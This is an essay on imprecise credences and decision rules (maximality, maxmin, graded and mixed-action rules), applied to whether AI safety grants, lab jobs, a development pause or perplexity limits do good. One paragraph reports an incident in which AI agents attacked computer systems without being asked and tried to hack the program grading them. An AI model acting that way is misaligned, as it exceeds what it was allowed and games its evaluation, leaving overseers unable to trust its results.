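Someone with a precise credence always accepts at least one of the two bets. If p is her credence in rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10. She declines A only if p is at least 0.6, and B is then worth at least $5. But if her credence is imprecise and p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality, she may then decline A and later decline B, even though taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

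One escape is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of her interval, here 0.45. Elga replies that she would then have to value a ticket paying $100 for rain at exactly $45. If her evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of exactly $45.

Another reply is that declining A narrows her interval to 0.6–0.8, so she then accepts B. But this changes her opinion about the weather even though she has learned nothing about it. By the same reasoning, someone who chose a rain poncho over a suede jacket would have to become more confident of rain.

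When she declines A, she could also make a plan to take B, and then take B because the plan requires it. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to Elga no better than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He compares her with someone who is offered only B. Both face the same possible gains and losses, have the same beliefs and care only about money, so he thinks rationality must require the same of both.

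In a 2026 forum discussion of Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter answered that an agent with imprecise credences has one choice among four plans: taking bet A alone, B alone, both or neither. Taking both leaves her better off than taking neither whatever happens, so she can rule out "neither" without consulting her credence. Elga's comparison still applies once she has declined A and is considering B, since nothing about B has changed. But DiGiovanni points out in *Should you go with your best guess?* that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their preferences. She can keep to her plan at that point because she has no preference between taking B and declining it. This shows that imprecise credences need not lose her money, but Elga asks for a proof that she must keep to her plan, which this doesn't provide. Chandler, in *Subjective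 Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has made his case.

The commenter concluded that altruists may find a combination of projects better than doing nothing even though no single project is. Suppose the two bets are grants, and "rain" is the claim that slowing AI development would reduce existential risk. A funder who assesses each grant alone may refuse both, although together they would certainly do 5 units of good. Real grants seldom offset each other so exactly. If the pair's expected value ranged from −5 to +15, funding both would also be optional.

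Elga's conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because he allows that the same evidence may permit more than one set of precise credences.

### The charge of arbitrariness

DiGiovanni's main objection to precise credences is that choosing one means picking a number over nearby numbers for no reason. He uses "credence" to mean a judgement of how plausible something is, not betting odds, so the number someone names under threat need not be what she believes.

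An appendix to his essay, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, traces the disagreement to whether any two events must be comparable in likelihood. It starts from comparisons, such as the judgement that rain is likelier than snow. A single probability function represents a person's comparisons if they satisfy a few conditions, including completeness, which requires that for any two events, either one is likelier or they are equally likely. Without completeness, but with an added coherence requirement, a set of functions represents them instead. The question for a funder is therefore whether she must be able to compare "this project reduces existential risk" with "this project increases it". DiGiovanni thinks she may answer that neither is likelier and that they are not equally likely.

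One could accept that her credence is a set of probabilities and still ask her to average them. Suppose her credence that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk runs from 0.39 to 0.60. If she gives equal weight to every probability in that range, the average is 0.495, which counts against the pause. But she could just as well describe the range in odds, from about 0.64:1 to 1.5:1, and give equal weight to those. The average probability is then about 0.51, which counts in favour. Weights based on intuition avoid this problem, but DiGiovanni expects different intuitions to conflict in the same way as the original considerations did. Intuitions can also be worse than useless, and he cites Philip Tetlock's finding that undergraduates forecast less accurately than random guessing would.

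He has two further answers to people who point to the success of precise forecasts. First, forecasters may gain from a second decimal place, but he knows of no evidence that they gain from unlimited precision, and the funder who acts on a credence of 0.501 is relying on the third decimal place. Second, small amounts of imprecision add up when a decision depends on several judgements. If a project needs four things to happen, and each has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 given the ones before, its chance of working is anywhere from about 2.6% to 13%.

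One objection is that an interval needs two unsupported numbers instead of one. DiGiovanni accepts that nobody can say why a range should be 0.45 to 0.65 rather than 0.42 to 0.66. He treats the interval as a rough model of vague beliefs, and says that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily. This reply is convincing when the verdict doesn't depend on the exact endpoints. A range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 includes values on both sides of one half even if its endpoints shift slightly. But if the range starts at 0.49, a tiny change to that arbitrary endpoint can determine whether the funder has a reason to act.

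Elga quotes James Joyce's view that the right response to ambiguous evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all", but philosophers have no agreed rule for setting the endpoints of an imprecise credence. White's principle is that the spread should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open. In AI safety, the evidence leaves open almost any chance that a given project will backfire, so a funder's credence would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Joyce regarded the principle as only the most extreme of several possible positions, but Mogensen notes that Joyce offered no specific replacement.

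Joyce's urn doesn't help the funder much, because the reasons for and against a safety project don't come in matching pairs as his coins do. She should presumably have a range of credences rather than a single one, and the range should be narrower than White's principle implies, but neither philosopher tells her how wide to make it.

### Maximality, the liberal rule and maxmin

Someone who accepts imprecise credences still has to choose a decision rule, and different rules can permit entirely different options. Suppose that a representor contains two probability functions, and that the expected values on these functions are (10, 0) for option X, (0, 10) for Y and (4, 4) for Z. The liberal rule, in Mogensen's sense, permits an option only if it is best or tied for best on at least one function, so it excludes Z. The maxmin rule selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which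 is Z.

| Rule | Permits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | X, Y and Z | No option beats another on both functions |
| Liberal rule | X and Y | Z is best on neither function |
| Maxmin | Z | The lowest values are 0, 0 and 4 |

Maximality permits Z, even though the chooser would think some other option better by 6 units whichever function she settled on. Mogensen admits that this is a drawback but thinks the liberal rule has its own. The liberal rule permits Z when the only alternative is X, and also when the only alternative is Y. It forbids Z when all three are available, although neither X nor Y is better than Z on both functions. Mogensen objects that the rule's verdicts cannot come from a fixed set of preferences between pairs of options.

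He also appeals to a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. They would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No precise credence fits both preferences, because the first requires a credence in black below 1/3 and the second requires one above 1/3.

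With imprecise credences, the red bet is worth $33.33 and the black bet anything from $0 to $66.67. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67 and the alternative anything from $33.33 to $100. In each pair, neither bet is better on every credence function, so maximality permits people to choose the bets with known chances, while maxmin requires them to. Mogensen argues that the liberal rule can't allow people to choose both of these bets, because no single credence function makes both better than the alternatives. But he also says that the liberal rule and maximality agree whenever there are only two options. If people face the pairs separately, the liberal rule therefore lets them choose the same bets, so Ellsberg's problem is better evidence against precise credences than against the liberal rule.

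Maxmin handles Elga's bets well. The woman foresees that if she takes A, she will also take B, because declining it would leave her with a lowest expected value of −$5, whereas taking it guarantees +$5. If she declines A, she will decline B as well, because B's lowest expected value is −$7.50. She is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so she takes both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not work against maxmin. He added that the midpoint rule is worse than he had thought, because Sarah Moss had described someone who follows it and whose bets match no precise credences.

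Mogensen still rejects maxmin as a requirement because it makes people act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. An option worth anything from −1 to +1,000,000 would rank below doing nothing. He thinks such pessimism may be rational but surely isn't required. The rule can also make a person pay to avoid relevant information.

Whether maxmin favors funding an AI safety project depends on whether the funder applies it to the difference she makes or to the total value of the future. Suppose she has two credence functions. On the pessimistic one, the future's expected value is 100 without the project and 110 with it. On the optimistic one, it is 500 without the project and 480 with it. If she applies maxmin to the difference she makes, she should not fund the project, because funding it has a worst case of −20 and not funding it makes a difference of 0. If she applies maxmin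 to total value, she should fund it, because the lowest expected value is 110 with the project and 100 without it.

### The August 2026 competition

Mogensen concluded in 2019 that no rule he knew was better than maximality overall. Several entrants in the August 2026 essay competition tried to prove him wrong, and the EA Forum published a selection of the entries. Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500. A defence of bottom-up bracketing and Magnus Vinding's essay on degrees of justification each received $1,500.

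The sponsor, Macroscopic Ventures, also offered up to $50,000 for either a decisive critique of DiGiovanni's argument or a solution as promising as existing approaches like bracketing. The three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning essays but did not award this prize, which remains open.

Clifton had helped DiGiovanni develop the argument under attack, and both co-developed bracketing, which served as the standard for a solution. When a reader asked about the judges' incentives, the organisers replied that Mogensen had no part in DiGiovanni's posts and that they had tried and failed to recruit other experts. The judges' specific comments on each essay are more useful than the fact that nobody won the prize.

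### Degrees of justification

Vinding objects that under maximality, a single credence function can keep an action from being required even if all the others favor it. He imagines beings who will be tortured for life unless somebody acts. Depending on the credence function, the expected effect of one action ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it, so maximality permits doing nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence then ruled out the extra nanosecond, maximality would require the action, even though much stronger evidence had made no difference before.

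A supporter of maximality can reply that other moral norms condemn standing by, and that the rule works well for ordinary goals. DiGiovanni says, for example, that no plausible probability function makes wandering blindly in the road safer than using the pavement. Vinding answers with a dilemma. If people take exotic possibilities seriously enough, such as that they live in a simulation, they may never find unanimity among these functions, even about the road. If they do find it for short-term effects, they will lose it abruptly at some point as they look further ahead, even though each extra day hardly changes their evidence.

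He proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. Suppose an option's expected value runs from L to U, with L below zero and U above it, and that doing nothing counts as zero. One simple measure is

D = (U + L) / (U − L)

D is close to 1 if nearly the whole range is positive and close to −1 if nearly all of it is negative. In the example from *A note against the maximality rule*, a pause in AI development is worth between −10 and +30, so D is 0.5. For the malaria nets whose effects ranged from −1,140 to +1,260 years of life, D is 0.05. Vinding suggests wagering on the best-supported strategies in proportion to how strong the case for them is.

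To compare two uncertain options, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one range from the midpoint of the other and divides the difference by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. Clifton objected that this makes the ranking depend on things the choice doesn't affect. In Vinding's own illustration, a representor has four extreme functions, and a background prospect worth −1, −1, +1 and +1 under them is present whichever option the agent takes.

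| | Expected values | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 | −1 |
| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

A ranks above B, but adding the background reverses the ranking. Vinding replied that this may be a principled result, since the background affects what people should expect in total from each option. An impartial altruist would find that hard to accept, because the background includes the welfare of everyone she can't affect, so her ranking of two AI safety grants could depend on what she thinks about life in distant galaxies. Clifton prefers to use the midpoint of the differences between two options, which the background doesn't change, but that rule can rank options in a circle. Elga's objection to the midpoint rule also applies here, because thin evidence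 again has to support an exact figure.

Vinding answers some of this by saying that the formula is only an illustration and that the degrees can themselves be vague. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the attack on maximality, but thinks that allowing vague degrees brings the original problem back. When he considers an action's total consequences, he sees no reason to think that the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end. If the pause might equally well be worth −30 to +10, then D could be anything from −0.5 to +0.5. Vinding replied that a graded rule leaves far fewer cases undecided than maximality does, and that for the best strategies the arguments in favour really are stronger than those against. Their remaining disagreement is over the evidence rather than the formula, since Vinding thinks the evidence leans one way and DiGiovanni thinks nobody can tell.

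Another entrant, who posts as Ameenah, accepts vague representors but argues that maximality is the wrong rule for them. In Ameenah's view, if nobody can say whether a function at the edge belongs in the set, its disagreement with all the others should not be enough to block a conclusion. Ameenah proposes ignoring a small margin at each end. If a credence runs from 0.49 to 0.69, cutting a tenth of the range from each end leaves 0.51 to 0.67. The whole range is then above 0.5, so a project with equal stakes on both sides becomes better than doing nothing. If the credence runs from 0.45 to 0.65, the same cut leaves 0.47 to 0.63, which still includes 0.5, so the comparison stays undecided. Ameenah concedes that many comparisons about the far future will also stay undecided, because functions near the middle of the set disagree too. A commenter asked for one example of an action that the trimmed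 rule would recommend.

Clifton suggests that it may be vague whether one option is better than another, which would remove the sudden jump that critics object to. Someone who has to decide would still need to choose a cutoff.

### Mixed actions

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) argues against DiGiovanni's conclusion while granting him imprecise credences. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99. You can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Each gamble saves fewer lives in expectation than the certain option on some credence in that range, so on DiGiovanni's view you can't justifiably prefer either gamble to the certain option. But no credence in the range makes the certain option best. Choosing it seems wrong, and Thornley concludes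 that you must be justified in preferring at least one of the gambles to it.

For readers not persuaded by this intuition, Thornley adds a fair coin. The coin decides whether you save 100 lives if the claim is true (heads) or 100 lives if it is false (tails). On every function this saves 50 lives in expectation, so it beats saving one even under maximality. Similarly, tossing a coin between X and Y is worth (5, 5), which beats Z. He cites a general result that, under certain technical conditions, any option that is best on no function is worse on every function than some such lottery. So if lotteries are always available, maximality forbids Z, and its main difference from the liberal rule disappears.

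DiGiovanni's claim that people are never justified in preferring one action to another is then false if even one real option is best on no function. Thornley's candidate is giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He argued that no amount of reflection could convince anyone that $5 does more good than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that this shows only that $5 is never better than both, whereas the argument needs something else to be better than $5 on every function. Thornley accepted the correction and withdrew the test. He still thinks that $5 to Make-A-Wish is best on no function, but showing this requires comparing it with everything else a donor could do with the money, which is much harder.

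He advises choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one of your probability functions. For example, you could maximize expected value using the probabilities you would give if forced to name some. He first described this as almost a return to ordinary expected value, but later agreed that he may have overstated the similarity, since a person with imprecise credences may use one function today and another tomorrow.

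Clifton found the argument neat but unpersuasive. He argued that continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He considered being best on one function too weak a reason to override other moral views. Thornley agreed that other moral considerations can make an option permissible overall.

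Clifton also doubts that people should have to prefer a lottery between two options to a third option when they prefer neither of the two to the third, since the preference disappears once the lottery is resolved. Thornley's principles have an even stranger consequence. Suppose W is worth (1, 1) and doing nothing is worth (0, 0). A lottery with a 60% chance of doing nothing, a 20% chance of (20, 0) and a 20% chance of (0, 20) has an expected value of (4, 4), so you must prefer it to W, although it will probably give you (0, 0), which is worse than W on both functions. Thornley replies that anyone who rejects this has to give up one of three principles that DiGiovanni seems to accept. One is that if an option is better on every function, you can expect your idealized self to rank it higher. Clifton would consider giving up that principle by adding functions to the representor, but worries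 that this could create too much imprecision.

### Which disagreements matter for AI safety

The safety project from earlier will make the future either 100 units better or 100 units worse. The table compares it with doing nothing for three ranges of credence that the project helps, using maxmin on the difference the funder makes.

| Credence that it helps | Expected value | Maximality and liberal rule | Maxmin | Vinding's D |
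|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.60 | +2 to +20 | Fund | Fund | 1 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −10 to +30 | Either | Don't fund | 0.5 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | −20 to +10 | Either | Don't fund | −0.33 |

In the top row, every credence in the range supports funding, so neither the choice of rule nor the dispute about precision makes a difference. Precision does matter in the other rows, where a funder who adopts 0.51 must fund the project and one who adopts 0.49 must not, whereas maximality lets each of them choose. But if Elga is right that the same evidence may permit several precise credences, precision alone doesn't give them a shared answer. A supporter of AI safety who claims that other altruists are making a mistake also has to show that 0.49 is unreasonable.

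Under a graded rule, the funder in the middle row should lean towards the project and the one in the bottom row should lean against it, provided that they trust their ranges enough to say where the middle of each lies. Trimming the ends of the ranges slightly would help neither funder.

Maximality and the liberal rule permit the same options when the choice is between one project and nothing, but they differ on cautious work. Suppose X is a campaign to slow AI development, Y is a campaign to speed it up, and Z is modest technical research that does a little good on every function. Maximality lets the funder choose the research. The liberal rule and Thornley's advice both forbid it and require her to back one of the two campaigns, even though she can't tell which is better.

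## Whether the sign of AI safety work can be estimated

The choice of decision rule matters only if the credence that a project helps could lie on either side of the break-even point. MacAskill (2019) gave an example of this in *Ask Me Anything!*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum. In it, Jane is deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She is confident that speeding up AI would be bad, but she doesn't know whether her work would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence that her work would speed up AI ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

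Suppose slowing AI down would do 100 units of good and speeding it up would do 100 units of harm. Taking the job is then worth +20 at a credence of 0.4 that it would speed AI up, and −20 at a credence of 0.6. Each option is best somewhere in that range, so the liberal rule lets Jane take the job or turn it down. MacAskill thought a longtermist with imprecise credences who used this rule would find almost every serious option permissible.

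Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that this was "an awfully (in)convenient interval to have". Among intervals of that width, only 0.4 to 0.6 averages one half, which makes the job's average value zero. If Jane's range were 0.38 to 0.58, the average value would be +4 and she should take the job, whereas a range of 0.42 to 0.62 would give −4 and she should turn it down.

This is a problem only for someone who averages over the range. Under maximality or the liberal rule, MacAskill's conclusion requires only that the range include one half, and an interval of that width does so whenever its centre is between 0.4 and 0.6. His conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the exact numbers he chose.

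Shulman also rejected imprecise credences in general, because people predict and decide worse when they make their probabilities coarser. He cited Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance*, which reports that coarser probabilities make judgements about international politics much worse. Jane's question is unusually close to those that can be used to test forecasters. It concerns whether another safety researcher speeds up a laboratory over the next few years, and someone who works there could gather evidence about it.

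He also objected to the claim that thousands of considerations point each way. He said that people who make this claim never list them, and that a serious search turns up a manageable number. Another participant answered that anyone can tell a story in which a well-meant action goes wrong, and that there are too many such stories to catalogue. Shulman's approach at least gives Jane somewhere to start. Her work might make DeepMind's products more reliable and attract investment, or it might reveal a danger that leads the company to delay a release.

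Even a short list may be hard to weigh. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable, so that a law or voluntary agreement could limit them. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track exactly which activities end up improving capabilities, and chose to count too much rather than too little. Unlike them, Jane doesn't have to worry about companies relabeling their activities, but their difficulty suggests that she could study the question carefully and still have a fairly wide range.

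MacAskill offered a possible response to cluelessness for people who focus on the near term. We should choose one option over another if it does more expected good over some period of time on every credence function, and there is no period over which the other option does more on every credence function. This resembles the later theory of bracketing. If Jane's work would clearly prevent some harm next year and its later effects were unclear, the principle implies that she should take the job. MacAskill thought the principle would be hard to justify in theory, though it matches how people think.

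### Two questions about any project

MacAskill assumes that Jane is right to think faster AI would be bad. A funder with a real project has to answer whether the outcome the project targets is worse than whatever would replace it, and whether the project changes the probability of that outcome in the intended direction. DiGiovanni, who credits this framework to Anni Leskelä, calls a project "outcome-robust" if the answer to the first question is clearly yes and "implementation-robust" if the answer to the second is. He warns that people often establish one and assume they have established both.

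DiGiovanni illustrates this with a numerical model of one AI safety research programme. He divides the future into four kinds. In three of them, someone settles space and makes their values permanent: a rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans. The fourth covers everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth settles space. The programme changes how likely each kind of future is, but not how good each would be. Its value compared with doing nothing is therefore

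ΔV = Σ Δp(X) × v(X)

where X runs over the four kinds of future, Δp(X) is the change in the probability of X, and v(X) is its value. DiGiovanni sets the scale so that the rogue AI's future is worth between 0 and 1. He describes his ranges as wild guesses.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
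| Malevolent humans | Set by the other three | −0.5 to +0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to +1.5 |

The first range includes both increases and decreases because the programme might speed up AI, make companies complacent, or attract people who would otherwise have reduced the risk more effectively. The last row is wide partly because the programme might intensify a race that ends in war. It might also leave space to alien civilizations, which could use it better or worse than we would. The four changes in probability must add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth.

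DiGiovanni then picks specific numbers from these ranges. In his first pair of estimates, the programme makes a rogue AI future two percentage points less likely. It makes the benevolent human future one point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points more likely and everything else 0.9 points more likely. The two estimates differ only in the value of the benevolent human future.

| Kind of future | Change in probability | Value | Contribution if benevolent future is worth 2.0 | Contribution if it is worth 0.2 |
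|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 or 0.2 | +0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |
| Everything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

In both columns the programme makes a rogue AI future less likely, as its designers intended. It still does harm in the second column, because it replaces a future worth 0.7 with a mixture of futures that are mostly worth less. With these probabilities, the benevolent human future has to be worth at least 1.42 for the programme to do no harm.

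Almost no single programme could change the probability of a rogue AI future by two percentage points, but smaller changes in the same proportions would not affect the sign of either total.

Another pair of estimates concerns the second question. In both, a rogue AI future has a value of zero, so preventing one is good unless something worse replaces it. If the programme lowers the chance of that future by half a percentage point, its total value is +0.0005. If it raises the chance by half a percentage point, and makes other futures worth 0.5 less likely by the same amount, its total value is −0.0045.

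In the last pair, the programme lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.2 percentage points in both cases. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the total is +0.0010. If only a fifth of it does and the rest goes to other futures worth −0.2, the total is −0.0003.

### Who would narrow the ranges

The reversal in the first pair depends on the unusual assumption that the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent humans' future only 0.2. If the rogue AI's future were worth nothing and the other figures stayed the same, the programme's value would be positive in both columns, at +0.0198 in the first and +0.0018 in the second. Someone who is confident that a rogue AI would create nothing of value can therefore dismiss this example.

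DiGiovanni takes the combination seriously because humans might reflect less than AIs before making their values permanent, or might be worse at philosophy or cooperation. These possibilities are worth considering, but to support his conclusion he also has to show that a reasonable person can't judge the combination too implausible to include. A supporter of the programme has to explain what she knows about the values of AI systems that nobody has built. Experiments might reveal something about those systems' goals, but how good the future would be if they achieved those goals is partly a moral question.

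The ranges also can't all vary freely. If the other three probabilities could take any value in their ranges, the chance of a malevolent human future could rise or fall by as much as 4.6 percentage points, more than DiGiovanni allows for any other future. A commenter asked why he had guessed the change for "everything else" rather than for malevolent humans. Estimating the change for malevolent humans directly would rule out some extreme combinations, but it would not remove his reversals, because in those examples the chance of a malevolent future never changes by more than half a percentage point.

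Another commenter would narrow the ranges by trusting some predictions about the far future, such as that extinction would be bad. The commenter complained that DiGiovanni's case looks stronger than it is because he says little about particular claims. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of lives saved per $100 also relies on a narrower range, since it assumes that safety work succeeds more often than it backfires.

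As the example with a worthless rogue AI future shows, a funder who has settled the values still needs to know which way her project moves the probabilities. Evidence can help more with that question than with the values, though how much it helps varies greatly between real proposals.

### Early publicity about AI risk

People who warned that AI might destroy humanity wanted developers to be careful. But hearing that a technology could be powerful enough to end civilization can also lead ambitious people to think it may be worth building. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to give such warnings, had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

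Altman knows why he helped start OpenAI, so his testimony deserves some weight, but it doesn't show how much later the same systems would have arrived if Yudkowsky had kept quiet. Other people might have founded similar companies once computers became fast enough.

Early publicity may also have made developers more willing to slow down. MacAskill said in 2019 that he expected new technologies to be safe by default, because people badly want to avoid dying. He imagined a defence company building a new kind of bomb despite arguments that a badly designed one would kill everyone at the company and their families, and put the chance that the company would blow itself up below 1%. But the company in his example knows these arguments because people have made them in the media. Self-interest protects people only from dangers they have heard of, so his example is also a reason to publicise the risks.

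By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did so in an essay, and *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk had echoed him. Decades of warnings may have prepared them to think this way. But Amodei cited recent developments, a sudden acceleration in AI progress and a serious incident involving AI agents, which might have alarmed him even without those warnings.

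There is some testimony that early publicity accelerated AI, and a plausible argument that it made developers more cautious. The size of either effect can only be argued about, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the warnings.

### Founding a laboratory to make AI safer

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start what he calls a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety.

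The obvious objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without the new laboratory, and that its example makes other developers more careful and cuts the risk by a tenth, to 9%. If the added competition then increases that risk by more than about 11%, it ends up above 10% and the laboratory has made things worse overall. Its founders could therefore be wrong about the sign of their total effect even if they did improve other companies' behaviour.

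Some evidence in Amodei's essay supports the objection. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to build their successors, and that this is starting to happen at Anthropic too. The company is therefore contributing to the acceleration that worries him. As evidence against the objection, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

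A race to the top also requires companies to copy one another's safety measures, and there is some evidence that they do. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this was a real sacrifice for the company, and called on Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later. Because OpenAI moved first, the episode is evidence that companies respond to one another, but not that a company founded for safety has to set the example.

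Safety-minded employees may also influence a company from inside, which is relevant to Jane. TechRadar's September 2026 article *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that the calls for a slowdown followed the resignation of one of Anthropic's leading researchers. That order doesn't prove the resignation caused the calls, but if the resignation did cause them, part of the benefit of joining a laboratory could come from being able to leave it publicly.

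None of this evidence shows how AI would have developed if Anthropic had never existed, which is the most important question. Anthropic's founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company safer, or they might have helped it move faster. Supporters and critics can offer only arguments about what would have happened.

### A pause in AI development

Bostrom's tentative early view that AI should arrive a little later than it would by default answers the first of the two questions. For a pause to help, it also has to produce that delay without putting worse actors in charge of development. In a passage of DiGiovanni's essay on best guesses, Nicolas Macé gives reasons on both sides. A pause could let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it could come while AI models are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to apply to those. Chips and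 new methods could also accumulate during the pause and produce a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends (an "overhang"). If only careful developers obey the pause, careless ones will gain on them.

The objection that models are too different was more persuasive in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

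By 2026 researchers had much more to study. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, and he reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. If he is right on both points, a 2023 estimate of the sign of a delay is out of date, because the value of a delay has changed since then.

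Amodei nevertheless wants developers to slow down rather than stop. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can probably be built safely. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks companies should pause their research as soon as possible. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

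They disagree about the pause largely because they disagree about how much time alignment requires and what China would do. There is some evidence about the second question. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead of China because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI systems take over more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how fast that research goes. If American companies used only a third of their computing power to improve AI, they would still be using three times as much as China has in total.

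The argument supports slowing down more strongly than it supports a complete pause, in which the American companies would use none of their computing power for research and China might use all of its own. Parrack also considers how the advantage could fail even during a slowdown. China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls on chips might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

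American politicians have been less optimistic. In the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi cites a Reuters report that US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the US lose its competitive edge over China. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed said that both Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose it aim to contain China.

Lifland hopes that a pause would signal seriousness, but it may not persuade Chinese officials to negotiate if they see it as a tactic. However, the experts were reacting to a proposal explicitly meant to preserve the American lead. A real pause would put that lead at risk, so it might be more convincing. Nobody has tried one, so predicting the Chinese response is still largely a matter of judgement, even with the evidence about computing power and public statements.

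### A limit on perplexity

The most detailed evidence concerns a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November for using perplexity to compare AI models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

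exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss, the other common measure, is the logarithm of perplexity. Under the proposal, developers would agree on perplexity limits and not train models below them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

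Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal but thinks perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Companies could make their perplexity look worse without making their models weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

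凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to what happened after pretraining.

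These comparisons show that a limit would leave much of AI progress untouched. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much by fitting an equation to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% of the rate for the best downloadable models, which improved by 13.3 points a year (95% confidence interval for the percentage: 35% to 75%).

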